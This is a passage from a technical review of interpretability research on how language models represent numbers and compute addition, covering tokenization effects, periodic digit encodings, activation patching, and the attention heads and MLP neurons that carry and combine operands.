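| Operands | Answer | Reversed digits | Usual order |
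|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 89.9% |

With reversed digits, splitting only the operands or only the answer into digits (the two mixed conditions) raised accuracy from 85 to about 99 percent, so these figures do not single out the answer's tokenization as the cause. Baeumel and colleagues rely more on the training curves, which were similar for models with the same kind of answer token. Models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole numbers often did not. However, those curves come from a single training configuration, and the best models in the mixed conditions used a learning rate ten times higher. In the usual digit order, accuracy does follow the answer's tokenization. Every selected model that wrote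 digits had perfect accuracy, whether it read the operands as digits or as whole numbers.

Linear probes give clearer evidence. The researchers trained one for each digit of the answer, using the vector at "=". With reversed digits, the probes could decode only the units digit in models that wrote one digit at a time. In the last layer, probes for the tens and hundreds digits were right 10 to 18 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. In models that wrote whole numbers, probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was harder to recover when the operands were also whole numbers. The researchers explain this with the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model computes what its next token requires and has no direct incentive to compute more.

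Testing the usual digit order is a useful check because the first digit then depends on carries from the right. As expected, the later digits became easier to decode in models that wrote one digit at a time. But probe accuracy now depended heavily on how these models read the operands. A probe for the second digit was right 29 percent of the time when the operands were split into digits and 69 percent when they were whole numbers. For the third digit, the figures were 13 and 56 percent. The answer's tokenization determines which digits a model must have ready at "=", but the operands' tokenization affects what else a probe can find there.

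Like any probe results, these do not show that a model used the digits the probe found or lacked the digits it missed. Probes with a hidden layer gave broadly the same results, except that they also found the tens and hundreds digits in the middle layers of models that read whole numbers and wrote reversed digits. They did not find those digits in the last layer. The researchers think these probes were doing part of the addition themselves.

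### Where the base-ten pattern comes from

The digit circles and the helix both depend on base ten, and Fu and colleagues investigated how models learn such a pattern. They distinguish a peak at period 10 from linear separability, which means a linear probe can classify numbers by their last digit.

Their proof that a peak does not guarantee separability uses a simple encoding. Each number n from 0 to 999 gets a single value,

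e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

Suppose an encoding places each number from 0 to 999 on a line, at A times its last digit plus B times its number of tens, so that 27 is at 7A + 2B. If A is 5 and B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly. If B is 31 instead, 27 moves to 97, between 30 at 93 and 31 at 98. A linear probe for ten digits can only cut the line into ten intervals, and each interval now contains every last digit about equally often, so the probe does little better than guessing. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

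In general, a peak shows that the average vectors of the ten groups differ. Separating the groups also requires the numbers within each group to vary little along the directions that distinguish the averages. Fu and colleagues found this difference in trained models of roughly 300 million parameters. They measured probe accuracy with Cohen's κ, which for ten equally common digits is

κ = (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9

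κ runs from 0 for chance performance to 100 percent for perfect performance. A transformer trained on 10 billion tokens of web text reached a κ of 85 percent for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, was trained on the same text. It had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its κ was close to 0.

To find out what in the text produces separability, they trained the same transformer on altered versions of it.

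| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4% |
| Model sees at most 64 tokens at a time | 72.0% |
| Model sees only one number token at a time | 45.0% |
| Model sees at most 2 tokens at a time | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0% |

All six models had nearly the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. How often each number appears in text is therefore enough to produce the peaks, while separability comes from the words and other numbers around it. The model trained on unaltered text also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. Separable digits may not be the cause, because randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them from text.

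Tokenization matters when a model learns from sums alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition of numbers with up to nine digits, using three-digit tokens. In 347812+231405=579217, the last tokens of the two numbers, 812 and 405, add up to 1217, so the model must write 217 and carry 1. Each answer token is a sum modulo 1000, which also determines the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In these models, a linear probe on the number embeddings recovered all three remainders almost perfectly.

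When every operand and answer fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance. However, some of these models had failed to learn addition beyond their training examples, which could explain the missing structure. A further experiment partly avoids this problem by changing only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a three-digit tokenizer produced the peaks and separable remainders, but a six-digit tokenizer, which turned most numbers into single tokens, produced neither. The comparison is still imperfect because there are about a million numbers of up to six digits, so each token would appear much less often in training.

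The number base also has an effect. Models that learned addition in base 15 had separable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while models that learned it in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor, which lets a model break the problem into smaller cycles. Splitting numbers into several tokens is therefore not always enough to produce separable remainders.

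In Baeumel and colleagues' small models, circular probes could not recover the answer's digits when each operand and answer was a single token, even though the models got 85 percent of the sums right. A network can apparently learn much of three-digit addition without representing digits on circles. Llama 3 also has three-digit tokens, but it learned from ordinary text as well as sums, and its number embeddings can be separated almost perfectly by their remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found the same separability in seven other pretrained models, the largest with 671 billion parameters.

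### Building an encoding in

*FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a periodic encoding by building it into a model. It gives every number a single token and encodes it as positions on circles with periods 10, 100, 1000 and so on, plus shorter periods for decimals. On six-digit decimal addition, a small transformer with this encoding reached 99 percent accuracy after 6,400 training examples, while models with ordinary number tokens needed 409,600. Replacing the base period of 10 with 5 reduced accuracy to about 1.5 percent, because digits such as 2 and 7 then fall on the same point.

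Circles suit addition because the angles add. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. These add to 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, the position of their sum, 62. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that a network would have to recover the digits, multiply them, handle the carries and encode the result again. In their tests on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, models using the periodic encoding learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, although the encoding had worked for three-digit multiplication in the original experiments. Models using an encoding based on the 64 bits that computers use for decimal numbers were nearly perfect on all three. But for averages of several numbers, ordinary tokens worked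 better than any single-token encoding. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra forward passes, which let a model work out the answer one digit at a time.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) keeps the digit tokens and puts an extra token before each number, with an embedding computed from the number's value. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, average accuracy rose from 68.7 to 72.4 percent. Accuracy rose from 24.5 to 36.7 percent on multiplication, but only from 66.0 to 68.2 percent on addition.

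These experiments show which encodings make arithmetic easier to learn, but not which ones pretrained models use. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) comes closer to testing what pretrained models use. Models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, but became equally accurate when given the pretrained number embeddings. Those embeddings have periodic features, but they may also contain other useful information.

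### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on mathematical or numerical reasoning in language models. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so. Readers of those 83 papers could not tell whether the difference affected the comparisons.

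A more specific problem for studies of models' internals is that the same position can have a different function in each model. If swapping the units digit of the answer to "27+35=" works at the last token in Llama 3 but fails in Gemma 2, Gemma 2 may not have computed that digit yet. A fairer test would add the 6 to Gemma 2's prompt and look for the 2 at the new final position. Similarly, replacing the vector at one operand token can change the whole of 27 in Llama 3, but in a model with single-digit tokens it may change only one digit, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B.

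Some findings carry over across tokenization schemes, such as Levy and Geva's digit probes, which worked in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences are harder to interpret. For example, pretrained models with three-digit tokens seem to have separate components for each digit of the answer, and those with single-digit tokens do not. The answer's tokenization could explain this, but the models also differ in how their operands are tokenized and in their training data.

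## How operand values reach the position where the answer is computed

In the models studied so far, attention copies the operands of a sum such as "27+35=" to the last token, mostly in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the numbers can stay at their own tokens for the first 15 layers and reach the last token in the next two.

### Attention first, then MLPs

Stolfo and colleagues gave the first causal account of how operand values reach the last token by patching GPT-J block by block. They repeated the experiment in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. In GPT-J, the largest effects came from the first-layer MLPs at the two operands, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This order suggests that the model processes each operand at its own token, copies it to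 the last token, and then computes the result.

To quantify their same-answer comparison, Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of the total MLP effect came from the last token's MLPs in the second half of the network:

RI = Σ_late log(IE + 1) / Σ_all log(IE + 1)

In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share of the MLPs' indirect effect was 40.2 percent for random pairs of prompts and 4.4 percent for pairs with the same answer. The share fell from 43.2 to 5.8 percent in Pythia and from 36.1 to 7.5 percent in LLaMA. Attention at the last token had its largest effect at layer 13 of GPT-J for both kinds of pairs. The late MLPs' share was also much lower, at 8.7 percent, when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so their role in arithmetic is not simply to output a number.

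These experiments treated all the heads in a layer as one unit and changed both operands at once, so they could not show which head carries which number. The indirect effect also measures relative changes in probability, so a patch that raises an answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 percent has a large effect even though the model would still give another answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, changed one operand at a time in prompts to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. Swapping the last token's attention outputs suggested that information from the prompt reaches that token in layers 12 to 19. They also applied the model's output matrix to the last token's vector after each block to see which token the model would predict at that stage. The first operand was the top prediction after at least one attention block in 49 percent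 of prompts, and the second in 45 percent. Neither was ever among the top predictions after an MLP block.

Usually only one of the two operands appeared this way. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats this operand as the input to a function and holds the other in a less explicit form. But the output matrix reveals only information stored in the form the model uses to predict words, so the second operand may be encoded differently.

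### A few heads do most of the copying

Most attention heads contribute little to arithmetic. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, compared sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that replace "plus" with "nothing". In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, fewer than 5 percent of heads had a substantial effect on the answer, and these heads attended mainly to operands and operators. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama-7B, where only three of the 1,024 heads reduced average accuracy by 10 percent or more when disabled individually. Disabling the most important head reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8 to 42.9 percent.

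In Llama-3-8B, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identifies three attention heads, L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21, that matter for all four basic operations. L16H21 is head 21 in layer 16, with both counted from 0. At the last token, each head attends to a different earlier token, either one of the two operands or the operator.

### The handover in Llama-3-8B

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, looked for the layer after which Llama-3-8B no longer needs the operand tokens. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347+285 =", with three-digit answers that the model outputs as a single token. Yan patched in the whole residual stream from a source prompt after a given layer (counting from 1), either at the last token or at all the other positions. A patch counted as successful only if the model output exactly the source prompt's answer.

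| Layer patched | Success at the last token | Success at all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | About 99% |
| 17 and later | 100% | About 0% |

Up to layer 16, the answer depends on the operands' vectors. From layer 17 on, it depends on the last token's vector, and replacing the operands' vectors has almost no effect. Those vectors may still encode 347 and 285, but later layers no longer use them to produce the answer.

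The two columns are not independent evidence. Moving the last token's vector from prompt A into a run on prompt B creates the same combination of vectors as moving all the other vectors from B into a run on A. The model gives one answer to that combination, so if every pair of prompts is used in both directions, the two success rates cannot add to more than 100 percent. A total well below 100 percent could mean that one operand had reached the last token and the other had not.

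Patching alone does not show that the model no longer needs attention in later layers. Both prompts contain the same words and plus sign, so later layers could still be reading these from the earlier positions without affecting the result of a patch. Yan therefore set the output of every attention block from a chosen layer onward to zero. Starting at layer 18 left at least 99.9 percent of the previously correct answers unchanged, while starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero. This test shows that the model still needs attention in layer 17, although Yan gives the boundary as layer 16 in some places and near layer 17 in others.

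A sharp handover also does not show whether the last token's vector after layer 17 contains both operands, their sum or something in between, because patching in any of the three would transfer the source's answer.

### Digit directions that rotate

Yan also examined how the last token encodes digits after the handover. For each raw sum of the units digits, from 0 to 18, Yan computed a direction by averaging the vectors of prompts with that sum and subtracting the average for the other sums. Yan did this separately for each tens context, meaning the last digit of the sum of the two tens digits.

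If the model encoded the units independently of the tens, the direction for a given units sum, such as 12, would be the same in every context. At layer 17 the directions were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to 0.41. But for each pair of contexts, Yan found a rotation within a small subspace that aligned the two sets of directions to a similarity of about 0.99. Rotation preserves angles, so the values kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another even though their directions changed between contexts.

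Yan then edited answers by subtracting the direction for one digit and adding the direction for another, for example to change 423 into 453. This worked with directions learned in the same context but mostly failed with directions from a different one. Rotating the directions from the other context first largely restored the effect, but random rotations did not.

The success of the rotated directions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yan fitted each rotation using the directions from the context where the edit would take place. With a similarity near 0.99, each rotated direction is almost a copy of one already known to work there. A stricter test would leave one digit out when fitting the rotation and then try to produce that digit. The failures without rotation are more informative, because they show that a direction for "tens digit 5" learned in one context does not work unchanged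 in another.

### How late the transfer can happen

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much communication between tokens they could block before Llama-3-8B failed. They developed the method on sums of three numbers from 0 to 100. They measured faithfulness, which is the share of the prompts answered correctly by the full model that the restricted model also gets right.

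They first prevented the tokens from using information about one another in the early layers. To do this, they replaced each token's vector after a chosen layer with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different operands elsewhere. For "27+35=", the vector at "35" would become an average over prompts such as "12+35=" and "80+35=". This average keeps the value 35 and the fact that it is the second operand of a sum, but removes any information about 27. The vector at "=" loses the information about both operands.

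Faithfulness stayed high when the tokens waited for 15 layers and collapsed when they waited for 16. Mamidanna and colleagues then allowed only the last token to read other positions, and only for a limited number of layers. All tokens could still attend to the start-of-text marker, which the model needs. Two layers of transfer, the 16th and 17th (numbered 15 and 16 in the paper), were enough to preserve 99.5 percent of the correct answers. Yan also found that the 17th layer was the last in which attention was necessary.

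A separate test blocked only the last token's attention to other positions, one layer at a time. Blocking it in the 16th layer greatly reduced accuracy on every task, and blocking it in the 17th did so on all but two.

The waiting experiment shows that the model can manage without earlier transfer of the operands, but such transfer may still normally take place. The experiment also does not show when the operator arrives, because the averages came from prompts with the same operator. L2H2, in the third layer, may already have copied it. The early layers still need to run in a suitable context. When Mamidanna and colleagues copied the tokens' starting vectors directly to the end of the waiting period, or processed each token on its own, the model got no answers right.

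The two-layer version worked less well for sums of two numbers, with a faithfulness of 85.4 percent in Llama-3-8B and 77.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B had no equally clear boundary, and even with seven or eight transfer layers they kept only 62 to 65 percent of their correct answers on two-number addition. Whether two transfer layers were enough also depended on how the problem was worded. Llama-3-8B kept all its correct answers for "The sum of A and B is", but almost none for a short word problem about cookies or a line of Python code, although the full model answered nearly all of these correctly.

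### Redundant routes

Patching the last token's whole vector replaces everything that has arrived there, whichever heads delivered it. The handover therefore shows when the information arrives but not how many routes it took. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested individual heads on 99 sums of three numbers that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly. They set the heads' outputs at the last token to zero, with these results:

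| Heads removed | Operand they mainly read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | First | 19.2% |
| L15H13 | Second | 37.4% |
| L15H3 | Third | 74.7% |
| L15H31 | Third | 98.0% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | Third | 41.4% |
| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | Third | 12.1% |

Attention head L15H31 appears almost irrelevant when removed alone, but removing it after L15H3 makes the model get another third of its answers wrong. Because the third operand has at least three routes to the last token, replacing one head's output with its output from a prompt with a different operand is also a misleading test. This replacement changed the answer to match the new operand in 98 percent of cases for L16H21, but in only 2 percent for L15H3.

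*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares such backups to an OR gate, which works as long as either input is on. Corrupting one input in a working run then has no effect, while restoring either one in a corrupted run is enough to recover the behavior. If the model needs both inputs, as in an AND gate, the pattern reverses. The paper therefore recommends treating the two kinds of patch as separate tests. Corrupting an input tests whether the model needs it, and restoring an input tests whether it is enough to recover the behavior.

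The order in which the operands arrive is less certain. The heads that Khan and colleagues tested read the second operand in the 16th layer and the first in the 17th. After the 16th layer, the last token should therefore hold only the second operand, and neither of Yan's patches should reliably transfer the source's full answer. Yet Yan reports about 99 percent success for patches to the earlier positions at all layers up to the 16th. This mismatch may arise because the prompts differ or because heads in the 17th layer read the second operand again. Patching each operand separately after the 16th layer would help establish the order.

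### Other tasks and wrong answers

A handover halfway through the network also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector at "Italy" with one for "France". Replacing it in earlier layers changed the answer to Paris, but when they replaced it in the top third of the network, the models still answered Rome. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a related pattern in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on school math problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the current prediction but had little effect on those for later tokens.

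Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found an exception. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, could still solve single-digit sums when they froze the earlier tokens' vectors at layer 16, so that later layers kept reading the same values. But its accuracy fell to chance when they skipped attention in the upper layers. Llemma had apparently finished processing the operands at their own positions, but its last token still needed to read from them. Experiments that only freeze the earlier positions therefore can't show whether the last token has already received the information it needs.

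Most of these studies also exclude prompts that the model gets wrong, which makes patches easier to interpret because a failed patch can't be due to the model's inability to do the sum. The exclusion matters little for Yan's experiments, where Llama-3-8B was right about 99 percent of the time. But GPT-J solved only 56 percent of the two-number additions in Mamidanna and colleagues' test, so its faithfulness score doesn't cover the other 44 percent. In those cases, an operand may never have reached the last token, or the later layers may have combined the operands incorrectly after both arrived.

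## How the sum is computed at the last token

Once the vector at "=" contains both 27 and 35, the later layers must add them to get 62. The best-known account of this step is the Clock algorithm, in which a model places each number on circles and adds the angles, much as a clock hand at 9 reaches 2 after five hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line.

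In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues described the method in small transformers trained only on modular addition. In modular addition, the count starts again at 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as hours do at 12. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks used three to eight circles. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by inspecting the weights and removing periodic components from the activations. Zhong and colleagues later named the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were trained on ordinary text, also add this way.

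### Adding angles

The table applies the method to 27+35 on the four circles of the helix.

| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |
| 35 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 126° |
| Total | 360° | 144° | 432° | 223.2° |
| Total without full turns | 0° | 144° | 72° | 223.2° |

The last row gives the position of 62 on each circle. The model needs no separate step to carry from the units column, because it adds the two full numbers on the long circle.

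A network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and adding two such pairs does not add the angles. To get the right point on the circle, it needs the trigonometric identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With period 10, α is 252 degrees and β is 180 degrees. The first line gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and the second gives (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95. These are the coordinates of the point at 72 degrees. Both identities multiply a value from one operand by a value from the other. MLP neurons are nonlinear and can produce or approximate such products, so they are a natural place to look for this step.

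The model must then turn the angles into a token. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the small networks do this with another identity. Each possible answer c gets a score that is highest when its angle matches the angle of the sum:

score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), added up over all periods T

The cosine and sine of each c are fixed numbers, so the network's output weights can store them.

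### Why one circle is not enough

A circle with period 100 is not sufficient on its own for small sums, even though it has a different position for every number from 0 to 99. The table shows why, using the scores of some possible answers to 27+35 and assuming that all four circles count equally.

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
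| 63 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 64 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.492 |
| 67 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
| 162 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With the long circle alone, 62 leads 63 by only 0.002, so a little noise could reverse the order. Adding the short circles increases the lead to 2.884. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives the same explanation for the short periods, as Feucht and colleagues note. That study also found that periodic components were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 trained further on the task, and it reported preliminary evidence of similar features in larger models.

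The short circles do not distinguish 62 from 72, so a model that adds this way should often be wrong by exactly 10. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others. They suspect that the errors arise when the model converts the helix into a token. GPT-J's final scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and also slope downward as the numbers get larger, which would explain why more answers are too low than too high.

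None of the four circles separates 62 from 162, because the two numbers differ by a whole number of turns on each. Modular addition requires discarding full turns, but in ordinary addition this loses the hundreds. A model therefore also needs the line or a circle with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark often found a period of 200 among the neurons that affect GPT-J's output most directly. This period may serve to separate sums below 100 from larger ones.

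### The components that add in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark first tested whether the vector at the last token contains a helix for the sum. They fitted the helix formula to a+b instead of to one operand, patched the result into a run on another prompt, and measured how much it raised the score of the right answer. At some layers, this nine-value fit raised the score more than the first 27 principal components of the real vectors did. Patching in the sum's helix also had an effect in Pythia-6.9B and a weaker one in Llama-3.1-8B.

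They then looked for the components that produce this helix in GPT-J, which has 28 layers (numbered from 0) with 16 attention heads each. They measured each component's total effect by patching its output and letting all later components respond, and its direct effect by letting the patch change only the final prediction. A component that mainly supplies information to later layers has a large total effect and a small direct effect.

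Patching 20 of the 448 heads at the last token had 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 into three groups.

| Heads | Layers | Tokens they attend to | Output resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14, with one each in 16 and 18 | The operands | Helices for a and b |
| 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last token | Helices for a, b and a+b |
| 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | The last token | Helix for a+b |

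To test the grouping, the researchers replaced each head's output with the helices assigned to its group and let the five late heads affect only the final prediction. The 20 heads kept almost 80 percent of their effect. They kept 70 percent when the researchers moved the mixed group's four heads into the other two groups, so the boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

The MLPs had larger effects than the heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95 percent of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs increasingly resembled the helix for a+b, and most of their effect passed through later components. From layer 19 on, the outputs resembled the helix less, and more of their effect went directly to the prediction. This suggests that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b and the later MLPs convert it into a token.

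The inputs to individual neurons show the same change. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total, and set the others to their average values. GPT-J still answered 80 percent of the prompts correctly. For each selected neuron, they modeled the value that enters its nonlinear function as

N(a, b) = Σ c_t t + Σ c_(T,t) cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)

Here t stands for a, b and a+b in turn, T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, and c and d are fitted values. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75 percent of the model's performance. Before layer 19, the fits relied mainly on the terms in a and b, and from layer 19 on they relied more on those in a+b.

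### A helix for the sum does not show a rotation

These experiments show where the model converts helices for the operands into a helix for the sum, but not how the MLPs do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small networks either.

GPT-J ordinarily encodes numbers as helices, so a model that looked up 62 in a table of stored sums could encode the result the same way. helix(a+b) would then fit the last token's vector equally well. The evidence from neurons is somewhat stronger because it shows periodic inputs at the layers where the sum appears, but a table organized by last digits would also produce inputs with a period of 10.

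A network can also use circles without the Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues found a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm, in some one-layer transformers. If a network simply adds the vectors for two angles, the result points halfway between them:

cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2)

The same holds for the sines. For 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, the halfway angle is 216 degrees, and doubling it gives 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72. The network must therefore double one angle instead of adding two angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a later analysis that traces the doubling to the MLPs, which approximate an integral. The length of the halfway vector depends on the difference between the operands. For numbers that differ by 5, such as 27 and 32, the period-10 vectors cancel, so the method needs other periods for such pairs.

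*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that the method a small network learns can depend on its training settings. If networks with one layer and one task can differ this much, a language model might well combine several methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also raise this possibility. They think Llama-3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm, because the sum's helix had less effect in that model and some of its neurons have patterns that they did not find in GPT-J.

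One test for rotation would be to turn an operand's period-10 angle by 18 degrees, halfway to the next digit, just before the MLPs that build the sum. If the model adds by rotation, the sum's angle should also turn by about 18 degrees, whatever the other operand is. If the model instead uses a table of digit pairs, there would be no reason to expect such a regular change, because the table has no entry for half a digit.

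### One MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues came closer to showing how the conversion happens. They used DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to look for the two inputs and the output at the last token, before and after each MLP. They tested sums of two numbers up to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The change from inputs to output came at layer 18 (the 19th of 32, since numbering starts at 0), shortly after the layer at which the closely related Llama-3-8B no longer needs the operand tokens.

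The table gives the IIA of the best subspace for each variable at that layer. For addition, the two inputs are a and b. For the other tasks, they are the starting month, day or hour and the number of steps to add.

| Task | First input, before the MLP | Second input, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
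| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Swapping the inputs was much less successful after the MLP, with the IIA for the starting month falling by about 80 points. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the MLP takes in the two inputs and produces the output.

The conclusion is less secure for plain addition than for the other three tasks, because it is less clear what layer 18 starts from. The sum is easy to swap after that layer, but just before the MLP, the best subspace for an operand of a+b worked in fewer than two thirds of cases, even with up to 16 dimensions. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands are already partly combined by then. Earlier layers may have begun the addition, or the model may represent the two numbers in a form that no small linear subspace can separate.

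### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. To find the ones that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace that DAS had found for the sum. They chose a cutoff by eye, and 28 neurons passed it. They then tested the neurons on sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Change to the MLP in layer 18 | Accuracy |
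|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| All neurons except the 28 set to zero | 86.4% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24.1% |
| Signs of the 28 neurons' activations reversed | 3.0% |

The 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition. Every other layer was still working normally when the 86.4 percent was measured, so that figure is not evidence that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Without them, the model still got 24 percent of the sums right, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing, so other components must supply part of the answer. Reversing the neurons' signs did more damage than removing them. This is expected if the neurons encode angles, because a reversed vector points to the opposite side of the circle.

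Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron also writes to the pair of directions that encodes the sum's position on the circle with the same period. The researchers had selected the neurons for their overlap with the DAS subspace, which they had trained without reference to circles, so the periods do not follow from how they chose the neurons.

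Neurons with the same period together produce the angle of the sum. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which its activation scales and sometimes reverses. When the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-5 neurons sum to a vector at about 144 degrees, the position of 22 on the period-5 circle. The period-2, period-10 and period-20 neurons do the same on their own circles.

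A Llama neuron multiplies two values, which lets it combine the inputs directly. In the hours task, one period-5 neuron's first value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between their two values this way in the hours task. In plain addition none of them do, and both values depend on both operands. This fits the low IIA for the operands, so the clearest examples of multiplication come from questions about time.

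It is unclear whether this amounts to the Clock algorithm. The outputs add up to the correct angle on each circle, as the algorithm requires, but Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons as a group carry out the trigonometric identities. A neuron that responds to particular combinations of remainders could equally well be an entry in a small table, so whether the model calculates the sum or recalls stored answers depends partly on how one describes such neurons.

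Two of the neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd from even. One responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other responds only when both numbers are even. When the researchers set just these two neurons to zero on the months task, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it. The equal-weight example predicts this kind of shift, because removing period 2 shrinks the lead of 62 over 63 from 2.884 to 0.884 and leaves its lead over 64 unchanged.

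The selection probably misses some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 selected neurons remained in the layer, most of the additional errors occurred on sums of two large numbers. A lower cutoff might have included neurons that help with these sums.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic used a different method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that breaks activations into many features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. They then traced which active features influenced the answer, and worked out what each represented by recording its activity at "=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

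"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. One of its features responds when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

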